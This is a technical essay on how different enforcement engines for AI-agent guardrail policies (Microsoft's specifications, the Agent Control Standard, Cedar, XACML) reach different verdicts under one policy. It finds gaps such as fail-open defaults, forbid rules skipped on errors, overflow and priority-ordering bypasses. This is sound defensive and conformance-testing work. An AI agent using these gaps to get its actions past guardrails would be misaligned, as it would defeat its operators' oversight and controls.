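# One policy, many engines: implementation-defined behavior and conformance testing for AI guardrails

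## What a shared policy, an enforcement engine and a conformance test are

A guardrail for an AI agent is a check, made before the agent acts, on whether the action is allowed. Organisations have begun to keep the rules in a policy file, separate from the agent's code, and they expect one file to work with whatever agent framework and policy software they use. A policy specification defines how to write these files and what software must do with them. An enforcement engine is the software or model that applies a policy to a proposed action, together with the code that carries out the result.

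Two engines can follow the same specification and still reach different decisions about the same action, because the specification leaves some choices to whoever builds the engine. Older fields of software have had this problem for decades and usually address it with shared tests and formal certification. For AI agents, it is still an open question how large the differences are and whether safety standards should require such tests and certification.

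### One email, from proposal to action

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next step. The agent acts through tools, which are functions or services such as a web search, a file reader or a mailer. A tool call is a request to use a tool, together with its arguments. Microsoft introduces its Agent Control Specification, a recent attempt at a shared policy format, using the example of an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the organisation. Suppose the model proposes to call the tool `send_email` with the address customer@example.com and the text "Your case is ready."

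The proposal has no effect until the host, the program around the agent, runs the tool. Before running it, the host stops the call at an interception point. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) lists four common interception points: a wrapper around the tool inside the agent's own code, a gateway in front of a server that offers tools over the Model Context Protocol (a standard way to connect agents to tools), a proxy on the network path, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call.

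Next the host describes the call in a form that policy software can read. In Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, this description is a structured record of the moment of the check, the call's arguments, and facts about the tool, such as its name and clearance level (here "internal"). The record goes to the policy decision point, the component that evaluates the policy. In this case the decision point finds a recipient outside the organisation and returns the verdict "deny". It could also have returned "allow", or "escalate", which passes the question to a person. Some decision points also return changes, such as an instruction to remove an access key from the arguments before the call goes ahead.

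The host then carries out the verdict and does not send the email, which is why engineers also call the host the policy enforcement point. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), an OpenID Foundation standard, defines the messages between enforcement points and decision points. It leaves the policy language out of scope, so a host can send the same correctly formatted request to two decision points and get different answers.

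When no valid verdict arrives, because the decision point is down or its reply makes no sense, a host fails closed if it refuses the action and fails open if it lets the action through. In Microsoft's tutorial, the reader deliberately breaks the policy file by pointing it at a field that does not exist, and the call is denied. Oathpost, the governance system that Shaw built and tested, fails open by default. Even a role set to "enforce" lets calls through with an alert when no decision is available, unless the operator changes the setting. Both defaults have some appeal, and an operator may well prefer a late alert to an agent that stops working whenever a server restarts, but the operator ought to know which default the software uses.

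### Four places where two engines can part

Give one policy file to two engines, and their handling of the customer email can diverge at any of four places.

1. How the host turns the action into input. Suppose one host passes on every recipient and another passes on only the main address. A rule against outside recipients will then catch an outsider in the copy line on the one and miss it on the other. Shaw's examples of such translation errors are a lost argument, a rewritten host name and a changed number.
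2. How the decision point evaluates a single rule. With identical input, one engine may compare addresses letter by letter while another ignores capitals. If the address is missing altogether, the comparison may come out false in one engine and stop with an error in the other.
3. How the decision point combines several rules and defaults. One rule may let support agents write to customers while another forbids outside mail. The engine needs some way to settle the conflict (a prohibition always wins, say, or the first matching rule does) and a default for actions that no rule mentions. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* names evaluation order, priority, default actions and conflict resolution among the matters it covers, and each of them is a chance for engines to differ.
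4. How the host carries out the verdict. A faulty host may forward a call in spite of a denial, or block it and record nothing. Timeouts and garbled replies belong here too. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, *External Verifier Contract* (2026), is largely about this step: it fixes how a host must read exit codes, timeouts and malformed output, as rules that a separate test suite for hosts can check.

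The four places need different evidence. Comparing verdicts alone doesn't test the last of them, since two hosts can receive the same "deny" and only one of them stop the email. Evaluation also works differently when the engine is a guard model, a language model that reads a policy in ordinary prose and judges whether an action breaks it. No fixed procedure then defines how to apply the rule, so only its wording guides the model's judgment.

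### Choices that a standard leaves open

The standard for the programming language C has an exact vocabulary for gaps of this kind. C programs have to work with many compilers (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) and on many sorts of machine, and the standard's writers had to state what a programmer could count on. ISO/IEC's *N1570 Committee Draft* (2011), a final draft of the 2011 edition, defines four classes of behavior. Three of them bear on policy files: implementation-defined, unspecified and undefined behavior. (The fourth covers local conventions, such as which characters count as lower-case letters.)

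Behavior is implementation-defined when the standard lets each implementation choose what to do but requires it to document the choice. The draft's example is shifting a negative number to the right, which moves the bits that represent it. Shifting −8 one place leaves a gap at the left end. A compiler that fills the gap with a copy of the sign bit gets −4, while one that fills it with a zero gets 2,147,483,644 for a 32-bit number. Both results conform, as long as the compiler's manual states which one to expect. GCC, a widely used compiler, documents that it copies the sign bit (sign extension), so it gets −4.

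Unspecified behavior is looser. The standard offers two or more possibilities, and the implementation need neither document its pick nor make the same pick every time. Celeste (2026), in *Strict order of expression evaluation*, has a compact case: two functions each print their own name and return a number, 1 and 2, and the program adds the results. The sum is always 3, but the two names may come out in either order. (An operator who keeps audit logs will see the relevance at once.)

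Behavior is undefined when the standard "imposes no requirements" on it. The draft's example is integer overflow, which happens when a calculation produces a number too large for its allotted space. The consequences can go well beyond a wrong sum. Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language* describes a common attempt to guard against overflow by testing whether x + 1 is greater than x. For a signed integer, the test can fail only if overflow has already occurred, and a compiler may assume that overflow never occurs. Many compilers therefore delete the test, which leaves the finished program without its safety check.

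Some gaps of this last sort are accidental. Svoboda points out that the 1999 edition's rule for remainders overlooked the most negative integer divided by −1. Arithmetic gives a remainder of 0, but readers had to conclude from the omission that the behavior was undefined. The 2011 edition said so explicitly. Elsewhere the wording is so unclear that some platforms treat a behavior as defined and others do not.

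The same distinctions apply to a policy specification. If theText requires every engine to document what it does on a timeout, an operator can read the manuals and choose. If it lets an engine that finds several broken rules report any one of them, the operator should not build an alarm that depends on the reported reason. If it does not cover an address field that holds two addresses, conformance guarantees nothing about that case, and an engine that reads only the first address complies as fully as one that refuses the call.

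Standards committees leave such choices open on purpose, and the C committee gave its reasons in the *Rationale for International Standard* (2001). One reason was that existing dialects of C had already solved the same problems in different and sometimes opposite ways, partly because the book that served as the early specification was imprecise. Svoboda adds that some behaviors still can't be fixed, because existing software relies on the divergent choices and any single rule would break part of it.

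Speed was another reason. Many C operations do whatever the hardware does, because one rule for every processor would have made simple operations slow on some of them. Checking that a program stays within the bounds of an array takes time at every access, so the C standard does not require the check and leaves the behavior outside the bounds undefined. The committee also wanted compilers to compete on quality and to be able to offer popular extensions and still count as conforming.

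Reasons like these can stop applying while the latitude remains. Celeste argues that this has happened with the order of evaluation, which was left open for the sake of compilers with very little memory. In an experiment that Celeste cites, Dos Reis, Sutter and Caves made Microsoft's C++ compiler evaluate function calls in strict order, without letting it take advantage of the new guarantee. Some benchmark programs ran slower and others faster, but none by more than 4%. The C working group's charter now says that undefined, unspecified and implementation-defined behaviors should be eliminated or reduced.

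For agent guardrails, the argument that platforms differ seems the strongest of these arguments. In Oathpost, a wrapper in the agent's code has access to every argument of a tool call but not to the network destination, while a network proxy receives the destination but has no definition of the tool. If a specification required the same input at both places, one of them would lack the necessary information. That is a good reason to let implementations choose, but it hardly justifies leaving their choices undocumented.

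### Text, code, tests and certificates

"It follows the standard" can mean several things, some of which involve much more checking than others. The specification is a text, not running software. A reference implementation is working software that the specification's publisher offers as a model. It settles many practical questions quickly, but other builders may copy its accidental behavior along with what was intended. When the two disagree, somebody has to decide which prevails. Microsoft says that "The spec is the source of truth" and that any departure from it in Microsoft's code is a bug.

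A conformance test suite is a shared set of inputs with the results that the specification requires. For the email rule, a case would consist of the policy, the record of the call and the expected verdict, and a thorough suite would also check what the host did next. What a case can test depends on how the specification classifies the behavior. If the specification fixes one answer, the suite can require that answer. If the choice is implementation-defined, the suite can only check that the engine behaves as its manual says. If the behavior is unspecified, the suite must accept every permitted answer. The suite can't test undefined behavior, because the specification sets no requirements for it.

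The C committee considered providing a validation suite but decided against it. It thought the suite would be a major undertaking, worried about legal implications, and feared that concrete examples "might bear more weight than the Standard itself". That last fear is reasonable, because builders under pressure will work to the tests and follow any mistake in them instead of the standard. Without a suite, though, each buyer must work out alone whether a product conforms to the standard.

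Self-declared conformance is a maker's own statement that its product follows the specification. The maker may have run a full test suite or only read the specification carefully. Certification is a formal statement by a named body that a product has met stated requirements, which usually include passing a test suite. In third-party certification, that body is independent of the maker.

A certificate may cover less than its holder thinks. The C committee observed that nearly every change to a compiler's settings in effect creates a different implementation. By the same reasoning, an enforcement engine that can be set to fail open or fail closed is two engines, and a certificate for one setting is little evidence of conformance under the other.

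Portability also depends on how authors write their policies. The C committee distinguished strictly conforming programs, which are written to be as portable as possible, from the much larger class of programs that at least one conforming compiler accepts. The guardrail equivalent of a strictly conforming program would be a policy whose outcome doesn't depend on any choice the specification leaves to the engine. An author can write such a policy only if the specification identifies those choices.

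### How a tester knows that an answer is wrong

Differential testing means giving the same input to several systems that should agree and comparing their answers. It doesn't require a list of correct answers, so a program can generate thousands of inputs and people can investigate the disagreements.

A test oracle is whatever determines whether a test result is correct. It may be an expected verdict written into the test case, or another engine's verdict on the same case.

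Comparing two engines can mislead as a test of correctness. The engines can disagree even when both are right, if the specification leaves the choice open. They can also share an error. Oathpost runs two separately written engines on every call and makes no decision when they differ on which rules the call breaks, but both use the same helper code to prepare patterns and address lists. A defect in that code would give both the same wrong answer. Comparing the engines cannot detect such a defect, which Shaw calls a common-mode fault.

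A suite with written expectations can catch such a fault if it happens to contain the right case. If the case is sound, a failure shows that the engine departs from the specification, but a pass covers only the inputs that somebody included. In Shaw's study, the handwritten cases missed a defect that 1,360 generated cases revealed. A very large integer in the arguments made the coding agent's hook skip the decision point entirely. Shaw also made small deliberate changes to the source code of the policy engines and their helpers. Of the altered versions that loaded, 25% passed every case. Some of those changes may not have affected behavior, so the figure is an upper limit on what the tests missed, but it comes from a suite with far more cases than most people would write by hand.

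A conformance suite also doesn't test the policy itself. If the email rule only forbids an agent from writing to outsiders, the agent can still send the payroll to every colleague, and an engine that allows this conforms to the policy.

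## What the agent guardrail specifications leave to each engine

The specifications for agent guardrails are all new and unfinished, and their clauses may well change. Microsoft has written two of them. The Agent OS Policy Engine is a draft of 16 May 2026, and the Agent Control Specification followed in June and is still a public preview. The similarly named Agent Control Standard is a separate project, which people at the security company Zenity help to coordinate. A fourth specification is still at the design stage. Companies already build on these specifications. *AGT Conformance*, the conformance page of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, lists four outside organisations with conforming products, at least one of them in production.

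### One manifest and one core

The policy file in the Agent Control Specification is a manifest that specifies which rule to consult, when to consult it, and which part of the host's record to evaluate. The rule is defined elsewhere, usually in Rego, the language of a general-purpose engine called Open Policy Agent (OPA). For the email agent, Microsoft sets one Rego rule to run before a tool call, applies it to the call's arguments, and adds an entry for `send_email`.

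There are eight interception points (Microsoft's term is "intervention points"): the start and end of a session, the arrival of input, the moments before and after each model call and each tool call, and the final output. At each point, the host gives the engine a snapshot, its full record of the situation. The engine uses the snapshot to build the structured record that the rule reads. This record contains the call, the facts about the tool, the whole snapshot and any annotations, which are findings from classifiers, outside services or language models that run before the rule.

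In the version Microsoft launched, the rule returns allow, warn, deny or escalate. Warn lets the action go ahead but records a concern. Escalate sends the action to an approval service, and Microsoft requires the host to fail closed if it has none. Under the Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the engine must respond to any internal failure by returning deny, leaving the content unchanged and giving a reason that begins with `runtime_error`. Policy authors may not use that prefix, so anyone who reads the log can tell an engine failure from a denial that came from the policy.

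Microsoft describes the engine as deterministic, meaning that the same manifest, snapshot, mode and dispatcher outputs produce the same verdict. Dispatchers are pieces of code that run the classifiers and call the policy engine, and the host supplies many of them. The verdict in a hard case therefore depends mostly on these inputs. The engine keeps no memory between calls, so the host must put everything relevant from earlier in the session into the snapshot. In Microsoft's example, a Slack token is safe for posting a meeting summary until the agent has read a confidential document. A suitable rule will block the post if the host includes the document's label in the snapshot, but without the label the same engine will allow the post every time. Two hosts with different classifiers can also get different verdicts.

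To demonstrate portability, Microsoft loads one manifest from Python and from Node, a system for running JavaScript, and gets "deny" from both. But the Python, Node and .NET kits all load the same compiled core, written in Rust. Microsoft's shared test cases, which compare .NET with Rust, mainly check that each language passes data in and out of that core correctly. They can't show whether an engine built separately from the specification text alone would return the same verdicts, and a bug in the core would affect every language at once. Sharing a core is still probably the easiest way to get agreement, as long as everyone is willing to run Microsoft's code.

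Builds of that one core can differ too. The Agent Governance Toolkit runs Rego rules only when the build includes OPA support and OPA is available. It runs rules in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, only when the build includes Cedar. A manifest that works on a developer's laptop could produce only denials on a server whose build lacks OPA or Cedar support.

### The Policy Engine draft, clause by clause

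Microsoft's Policy Engine draft is a better place to look for differences in evaluation, because it defines its own rule language. Each rule has a name, a condition, an action and a priority. The condition compares one field of the host's input with a fixed value. Microsoft's libraries in Python, TypeScript, Rust, .NET and Go must all follow the draft.

Section 1.3 uses the label "Pure Specification" for what every engine must do and "Default Implementation" for what Microsoft's own engine does and others may vary. But the clauses that leave the most room for disagreement are labeled "Pure Specification", so readers can't rely on the labels to find the open choices.

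Under section 5.2, a condition that refers to a field the host has not supplied is false and must not cause an error. This helps portability but can keep prohibitions from taking effect. For example, a rule might deny an action when `agent_id ne "admin"`, meaning that the agent is anyone other than the administrator. If an agent has no identity, the condition is false and the rule does not fire. Section 3.2 sets the default action to allow unless the author changes it, so the anonymous agent goes ahead. In Microsoft's tutorial for the Agent Control Specification, by contrast, a reference to a field that didn't exist led to a denial.

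Section 5.3 covers fields of the wrong type, such as text where the rule expects a number. It calls the behavior "implementation-defined" and requires only that the engine not raise an unhandled exception (an error that no part of the program catches). The draft does not define "implementation-defined" and, unlike the C standard, does not require implementers to document their choice, so the behavior is closer to what C calls "unspecified".

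Sections 14.3 and 16.1 appear to contradict each other on what an engine must do when an external backend fails. An engine may consult such backends, OPA for example, when none of its own rules matches. If a backend returns an error, section 14.3 requires the engine to skip it and try the next, and to apply the default action if they all fail. Section 16.1 requires the engine to deny after any unhandled exception, and its list of cases includes errors in communicating with external backends. The two sections are compatible only if "unhandled" excludes failures that a backend catches itself and reports in the result's error field. Section 14.3 then covers those failures, and 16.1 covers failures that escape the backend as exceptions.

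Suppose that the OPA server is down and the default is allow. If the adapter catches the refused connection and reports it, the email goes out. If the adapter lets the exception through, the engine blocks the email. Both adapters follow the draft, but the one that handles the error makes the engine more permissive. A strict reader could object that 16.1 also forbids an engine to allow an action when it cannot determine whether the action is permitted. On that reading, though, the fallback in 14.3 could never apply a default of allow, and the draft has no such exception. An operator can avoid the problem by setting the default to deny.

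Conflicting rules are a more serious problem. Under section 7.1, the engine sorts the rules by priority, highest first, and applies the first one that matches without evaluating the rest. Section 18.1 has a different principle: "A deny from any source blocks the action."

A small change to the draft's example in section 21.2 brings sections 7.1 and 18.1 into conflict. An organisation's root policy has a rule called `no-delete`, with priority 200, that denies the tool `delete_resource`. A subfolder's policy has an allow rule with the same name and priority 300, meant to replace it. Section 11 requires the engine to drop the replacement, because a child policy may never override a parent's deny. But if the subfolder's rule has a different name, such as `dev-delete`, it no longer counts as a replacement. The engine then keeps both rules and sorts the allow rule first, so the deletion goes ahead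 under 7.1, although 18.1 requires the engine to block it.

The draft can be read as consistent if section 18.1 governs only how policies are merged. Deny rules then accumulate in the merged list and no child policy can remove them, but the engine still evaluates the list in priority order. This reading has a serious weakness, because anyone who can write a subfolder policy can bypass the organisation's prohibition by adding a rule with a new name. Section 20.1 supports the merging-only reading, since its minimum requirements for conformance include first-match evaluation and the ban on overriding a parent's deny but omit section 18. However, the merging requirement in *AGT Conformance* cites section 18, so a builder could defend either choice.

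Section 13.2 of the draft also names four strategies for settling conflicts, and every engine must support all four. By default, the highest priority wins, while under one alternative any deny wins. The policy file has no field for choosing a strategy, so the operator has to set it somewhere else, and the same file can have different effects in two correctly built installations.

The draft does not mention ties in priority. Priority defaults to 0, so ties must be common. Python's built-in sort keeps equal items in their original order, but the ordinary sorting functions in Go and .NET do not guarantee this. If an allow rule and a deny rule with the same priority both match, the verdict may depend on which sorting function the engine uses.

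The gap that seems most worth fixing is the lack of a default action when an engine refuses to search for policies. An engine can search for policy files folder by folder, from the place where the agent acts up to a fixed root. If an attacker supplies a path that leads outside the root, section 12.4 requires the engine to refuse to search and return an empty set of policies. Section 7.3 then takes the default action from the most specific policy in the set, but an empty set has none. For engines that don't search by folder, the same section makes the default allow when no policy is loaded. An engine that borrows this rule may let the attacker's action through, while one that treats the empty set as an error will deny it.

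The way an engine formats arguments can also affect whether a blocked pattern matches. Section 10.3 requires a search for blocked patterns in "the string representation of the arguments" but doesn't define that representation. For an argument called `admin` with the value true, Python's plain conversion to text gives `{'admin': True}`, JavaScript's usual conversion gives `{"admin":true}`, and Python's JSON library gives `{"admin": true}`, with a space after the colon. The blocked pattern `"admin": true` matches only the last of these.

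Section 19.3 requires engines to ignore unknown fields silently, so that an older engine can load a newer policy. Suppose a later version of the format adds an expiry date to rules, and an author uses it to allow outside mail until Friday. An engine built for version 1.0 ignores the date and allows outside mail indefinitely. If the new field narrows a prohibition instead, the old engine blocks too much. The draft doesn't require engines to refuse a file whose version number they don't recognise. Spelling mistakes also go unreported under this rule. If an author types `acton: deny` under the defaults, the engine ignores the misspelled field and applies the built-in default, which is allow.

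### A token limit that arrives as text

Section 5.3 is enough to give one ordinary rule two outcomes. Suppose an organisation wants to stop requests of more than 4,096 tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. It writes this policy:

```
rules:
  - name: token-limit
    condition:
      field: token_count
      operator: gt
      value: 4096
    action: deny
defaults:
  action: allow
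```

The host reads the count from a web header, where everything is text, and passes on "5000" instead of the number 5000.

Engine A cannot compare text with a number, so it treats the condition as false, as section 5.2 does for a missing field. Because no rule has matched and the operator has set up no backends, the engine applies the default under section 7.1, and the request goes through.

Engine B treats the mismatch as a failed evaluation. It catches the error, because section 5.3 forbids unhandled exceptions, and returns the denial that section 16.2 prescribes for errors, along with an audit entry marked as an error.

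An assessor would have a hard time failing either engine on this text, though neither engine's defence is conclusive. A critic of engine A would cite section 16.1 again, because the engine allowed an action without being able to tell whether the policy permitted it. But 5.3 would leave hardly any choice if every mismatch had to end in a denial, and 5.2 already accepts "false" for a missing value. A critic of engine B could argue that 16.1 applies to unhandled exceptions and that B handled its own. But 16.1 expressly lists errors during condition matching, and nothing in 5.3 limits the engine's choice to true or false. Each engine also meets the requirement in Microsoft's conformance page that the same input and policy give the same decision, since each is consistent with itself.

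Engine C silently converts "5000" to a number and denies the request because it is over the limit. The policy writer surely wanted that denial, but the conversion violates section 5.3, which prohibits implicit conversion.

| Value that the host sends | Engine A: mismatch is false | Engine B: mismatch is an error | Engine C: converts the text (does not conform) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000, a number | deny | deny | deny |
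| "5000", text | allow | deny | deny |
| "3000", text | allow | deny | allow |

The last row suggests that engine B has risks too. With this host, it blocks every request that reaches the rule, however small, and an operator under pressure may respond by switching off the check.

The author can write the policy so that both engines reach the same decision whichever behavior they implement. If the rule allows requests with a `token_count` of at most 4,096 and the default is deny, both conforming engines deny both text values. Legitimate requests from this host will fail until somebody corrects the number format, but they will fail on every engine, which makes the fault much easier to find. However, the author has to know about the problem in advance.

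A test suite can do little about section 5.3 as it stands, beyond checking that "5000" doesn't crash the engine.

### Which answers exist

Engines can also use different lists of possible verdicts. Section 6 of the Policy Engine draft lists allow, deny, audit and block. Block is another name for deny, and audit means that the action goes ahead but the engine must log it for review. Microsoft's conformance page cites the same section for a requirement that an engine use exactly five values (ALLOW, DENY, MODIFY, STEP_UP and DEFER). Only ALLOW and DENY are in section 6. On a literal reading, no engine can meet both documents, because the draft requires it to support `audit` and the conformance page forbids it to emit that value. Presumably one of the documents is out of date, and until Microsoft corrects it, whoever wrote the tests has in effect chosen which one engines must follow.

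| Document | Action goes ahead | Goes ahead with changes | Action stops | Waits for a person or for more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Engine draft, section 6 | allow, audit | no verdict, but a separate field can hold new arguments | deny, block | none |
| Microsoft's conformance page | ALLOW | MODIFY | DENY | STEP_UP, DEFER |
| Agent Control Specification at launch | allow, warn | no verdict, but a separate redaction effect | deny | escalate |
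| Agent Control Specification in the toolkit | allow, warn | transform | deny | escalate |
| Agent Control Standard 0.1.0 | allow | modify | deny | ask, defer |

The last column has an empty cell because the Policy Engine draft has no verdict that means "ask somebody". The draft does have a setting called `require_human_approval`, but since the standard interceptor can't return such a verdict, Section 10.3 has it deny every tool call when the setting is on. If an operator moves a policy from the Agent Control Specification and turns "escalate" into this setting, the engine will block the email without asking anyone.

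The two rows for the Agent Control Specification differ because Microsoft's engineers changed it when they made it the policy layer of version 5.0 of the Agent Governance Toolkit. The toolkit lists five divergences from the original: a transform verdict replaces effects, verdicts can include evidence, Cedar becomes a built-in policy type, the manifest gains a section on approval, and the toolkit merges policies from different folders before the engine receives them. Microsoft's launch example and the toolkit's adapted version both use version number 0.3.1-beta, so a manifest's version line does not show which of the two specifications it was written for.

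Removing effects is the change most likely to cause harm. In the original vocabulary, which the Agent Control Specification's guide for contributors still prescribes, an effect is a change limited to the item under judgment. For example, a policy could return "allow" with an effect that removes an access key from a message. If someone moves that policy to an engine without effects, the engine may reject the unrecognised verdict, fail closed and block the message, or it may ignore the effect and send the message with the key still in it. The list of divergences doesn't specify which should happen. Moving a policy the other way is less risky, because the original version has no transform verdict and its fail-closed rule should lead to a denial.

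### A standard for the messages

Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, compares the Agent Control Standard to OpenTelemetry, a common format in which software from many vendors reports what it is doing. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, is a founding contributor to the standard. The standard defines the messages between an agent and a separate "Guardian Agent", which acts as the policy decision point, but each vendor decides how its Guardian reaches a verdict. As with the OpenID Foundation's standard, two implementations can send correct messages and still reach different verdicts.

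Version 0.1.0 of the Agent Control Standard defines 16 interception points, which it calls hooks. The mandatory core includes only six: the start of a session, an incoming message or other trigger, a tool call, the tool's result, the agent's response and the end of the session. The standard recommends the other ten where the host can observe the event. One of these covers writing to the agent's long-term memory, so a rule against storing customer data there will never run on a host that has only the core hooks.

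The standard does make such differences visible. At the start of a session, the two sides exchange lists of what they support, including optional "profiles" for matters such as audit records or cryptographic signatures. A Guardian may refuse the session if its policy needs a profile that the agent lacks. This exchange is closer to C's documented choices than anything in Microsoft's Policy Engine draft. In one respect it is better than a manual, because the software can act on the declaration before the agent does anything. But a Guardian doesn't have to refuse, so a permissive one may accept an agent whose actions it can only partly check.

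Other choices are not visible, such as how far a Guardian trusts a piece of data. One optional profile records where each piece of data came from, which helps a Guardian stop an agent from obeying instructions in an untrusted web page. The profile has a field for the level of trust, but the expected practice in this version is to leave it empty and let each Guardian work out trust from the data's origin under local policy. Guardians may therefore assign different levels of trust to the same page.

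The clearest unintended gap is the "defer" verdict, which means that the Guardian cannot decide yet. Its message can include a list of facts the Guardian still needs, a time limit, and a decision to apply when time runs out. During work on version 0.1.0, a reviewer filed an issue in the Agent Control Standard's repository that sets out two reasonable readings. In the first, the verdict is final, so the agent waits out the time limit and then applies the stated decision. In the second, the agent sends the missing facts and the Guardian judges again.

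Suppose the Guardian requires a case number before it approves the customer email, and its fallback decision on timeout is "deny". An agent built on the reading that it should only wait never sends the number, so at the timeout it drops an email that the Guardian would have approved. An agent built on the other reading should send the number, but no message is defined for doing so. The reviewer leans towards the second reading, since a list of required facts has little point otherwise, and warns that two conforming implementations "will not interoperate on any deferred decision" until the text specifies which reading is correct. In the same issue, the reviewer asks what happens if the fallback decision is "ask" and the agent has declared that it cannot ask anyone. All five verdicts are part of the mandatory core, so in principle no such agent should exist.

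The list of verdicts grew quickly. The Agent Control Standard's launch announcement named only allow, deny and modify, so a product built from it would not handle the later verdicts "ask" and "defer". In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), an open community for the security of generative AI, announced that it had received the standard as a donation.

The remaining specification, the Agent Policy Specification (APS), is mostly a plan. According to *What is APS?*, the specification will cover three interception points between an agent and its language model, where a runtime can check messages, tool calls and model responses. For each point, it will define the input format, how policies combine, and what the runtime must do with a decision. These cover most of the ways engines can differ. But the core text is still in progress, and the conformance test suite is only planned.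 A TypeScript reference implementation is in pre-release, and the project plans another in Java. If different people write the two implementations from the text, without sharing a core, differences between them could expose ambiguities that would go unnoticed with Microsoft's single Rust core.

How often any of this affects a real agent depends on which engines are in use and what hosts send them, and the specifications alone can't answer that. Microsoft's five libraries may all treat the text "5000" as a failed match, in which case the freedom section 5.3 allows has made no difference among them so far. Hosts may almost never send a number as text, or one popular framework may do it on every call. An engine can also violate a clear clause because of a bug, which can only be found by running the software.

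## How XACML, Rego and Cedar give the same rule different meanings

The Agent Control Specification leaves rules to be written in languages such as Rego and Cedar, so moving a guardrail to another engine can mean rewriting it in another language. A rule that looks the same in both languages may still give different answers when information is missing. XACML, an older access control standard, is a useful third case because it covers missing information in far more detail than the agent specifications do.

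Suppose a company that owns the domain corp.example lets its employees send email but forbids email to other domains. An employee's agent proposes an email, but the host leaves the recipient's domain out of the request, which could easily happen if the mail tool takes a contact's ID instead of an address. Whether the email is sent depends on the policy language, and often on details of the rule's wording that make no difference when the domain is present.

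### Cedar: a prohibition that drops out

Some agent platforms check tool calls with Cedar. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes a handler that turns each tool call into a Cedar request and copies the tool's arguments into the request's context. If the model omits an optional argument, the context may therefore lack that attribute.

Every Cedar policy either permits or forbids, so the email rule takes two:

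```
permit (
  principal in Group::"employees",
  action == Action::"sendEmail",
  resource
);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"sendEmail",
  resource
) when { context.recipientDomain != "corp.example" };
```

According to *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024), Cedar's engine returns Allow if the request satisfies at least one permit policy and no forbid policy, and otherwise returns Deny. The engine ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation.

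Here the request satisfies the permit policy. The forbid policy refers to an attribute that doesn't exist, which causes an error, so the engine ignores that policy. With one satisfied permit and no satisfied forbid, the engine returns Allow. The response also lists the error, but a host that reads only the decision will send the email.

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) describes almost the same case. A policy forbids connections to an administrator's endpoint unless the context has `viaAdminNetwork` set to true. The policy's author expected the host to set this key to false for calls from other networks, but the host omits it, and the engine allows the connection.

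Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives good reasons for most of Cedar's design. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* describes a photo-sharing application whose users create permit policies by sharing albums, while the company adds a forbid policy to protect private photos. A forbid policy always overrides a permit policy, so a user who shares too much can't undo the company's rule. Readers can consider the policies one at a time because their order never affects the result. Cedar denies requests by default, as does IAM, AWS's older permission system.

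Skipping errors is harder to defend. According to a comment in Cedar's source code, the developers debated other modes, but the engine has only this one. Its appeal is probably that it preserves availability. If every error led to a denial, one user's broken sharing policy could lock other people out of their photos. But although skipping a broken permit policy only takes away a permission, skipping a broken forbid policy can allow requests that the policy was meant to block.

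Disselkoen and colleagues proved that any satisfied forbid policy leads to a denial, and they test the production engine against the model used in the proof. In the email example, the email can go out without contradicting the theorem, because a forbid policy that ends in an error is not satisfied.

The designers' main answer to the problem is a validator, which checks policies before use against a schema, a description of the data that the application will supply. If the schema marks `recipientDomain` as optional, the validator rejects the forbid policy because it reads the attribute without first checking that it exists. The author can then add the check in either of two ways:

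```
when   { context has recipientDomain &&
         context.recipientDomain != "corp.example" }

unless { context has recipientDomain &&
         context.recipientDomain == "corp.example" }
```

Both the `when` and `unless` versions pass validation. With `when`, a missing domain makes the condition false, so the forbid policy doesn't apply and the email goes out, this time without an error in the response. With `unless`, the forbid policy applies and the engine denies the email. The validator usefully forces the author to consider the missing domain, but it can't check whether the policy produces the outcome the author wants.

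If the schema marks the domain as required, the validator accepts the original policy, and the host must supply the domain. According to Cedar's documentation, the application is responsible for this by default, and separate tools are available for checking requests. If the host omits the domain and doesn't use those tools, the result is still Allow. As another safeguard, One Cloud Please suggests overriding an Allow whenever the response contains errors.

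Validation also doesn't detect integer overflow. Suppose a forbid policy blocks payments when `context.spentToday + context.amount > 10000`. If an agent has spent 1 today and proposes the largest amount that fits in 64 bits, the sum overflows. The engine then skips the forbid policy, and any permit policy that covers the payment allows it. Writing the test as `context.amount > 10000 - context.spentToday` avoids the overflow, but authors who don't know about the risk won't think to do this.

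### XACML: an explicit "don't know"

Cedar has two possible decisions, while OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines four. Besides Permit and Deny, an XACML decision point can return NotApplicable when no policy matches the request, or Indeterminate when it cannot decide, for example because of an error. A newer OASIS committee draft, ACAL 1.0, keeps the same four.

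OASIS also defines three kinds of enforcement point. A deny-biased point allows an action only if the decision is Permit, while a permit-biased point blocks an action only if the decision is Deny. A base enforcement point allows on Permit and blocks on Deny, but its behavior on NotApplicable and Indeterminate is "undefined".

Permit-biased enforcement is risky. *Detecting Incompleteness, Conflicting and Unreachability XACML Policies using Answer Set Programming* (Ramli, 2015) describes an intruder who gets in by finding a request that no policy covers. OASIS similarly warns about web servers that treat NotApplicable as Permit, because one address can have many equivalent spellings and a policy that fails to match one of them opens access. Ramli's tool searches policies for gaps in coverage, but it ignores Indeterminate, so it would miss an email that goes out because of an error.

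XACML resolves conflicts between rules with a combining algorithm, which the author names in the policy. Under deny-overrides, one Deny overrides any number of Permits. Permit-overrides does the reverse. First-applicable uses the result of the first rule that matches. Only-one-applicable works on whole policies and returns Indeterminate if more than one applies. Two other algorithms return only Permit or Deny. Deny-unless-permit returns Permit if any rule does, even if another returns Deny. Permit-unless-deny returns Permit unless some rule returns Deny.

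Suppose the XACML policy for the email has one Permit rule for employees, one Deny rule for outside domains, and the deny-overrides combining algorithm. The `MustBePresent` setting, which is set on each reference to an attribute, determines how XACML handles the missing domain.

When `MustBePresent` is false, the default, the missing domain becomes an empty collection of values, and a match against an empty collection is false. If the Deny rule compares the domain with a list of known outside domains, the rule doesn't apply and the decision is Permit. Since nobody can list every outside domain, the author may instead test that the domain is *not* corp.example. The comparison with corp.example is then false, its negation is true, and the decision is Deny.

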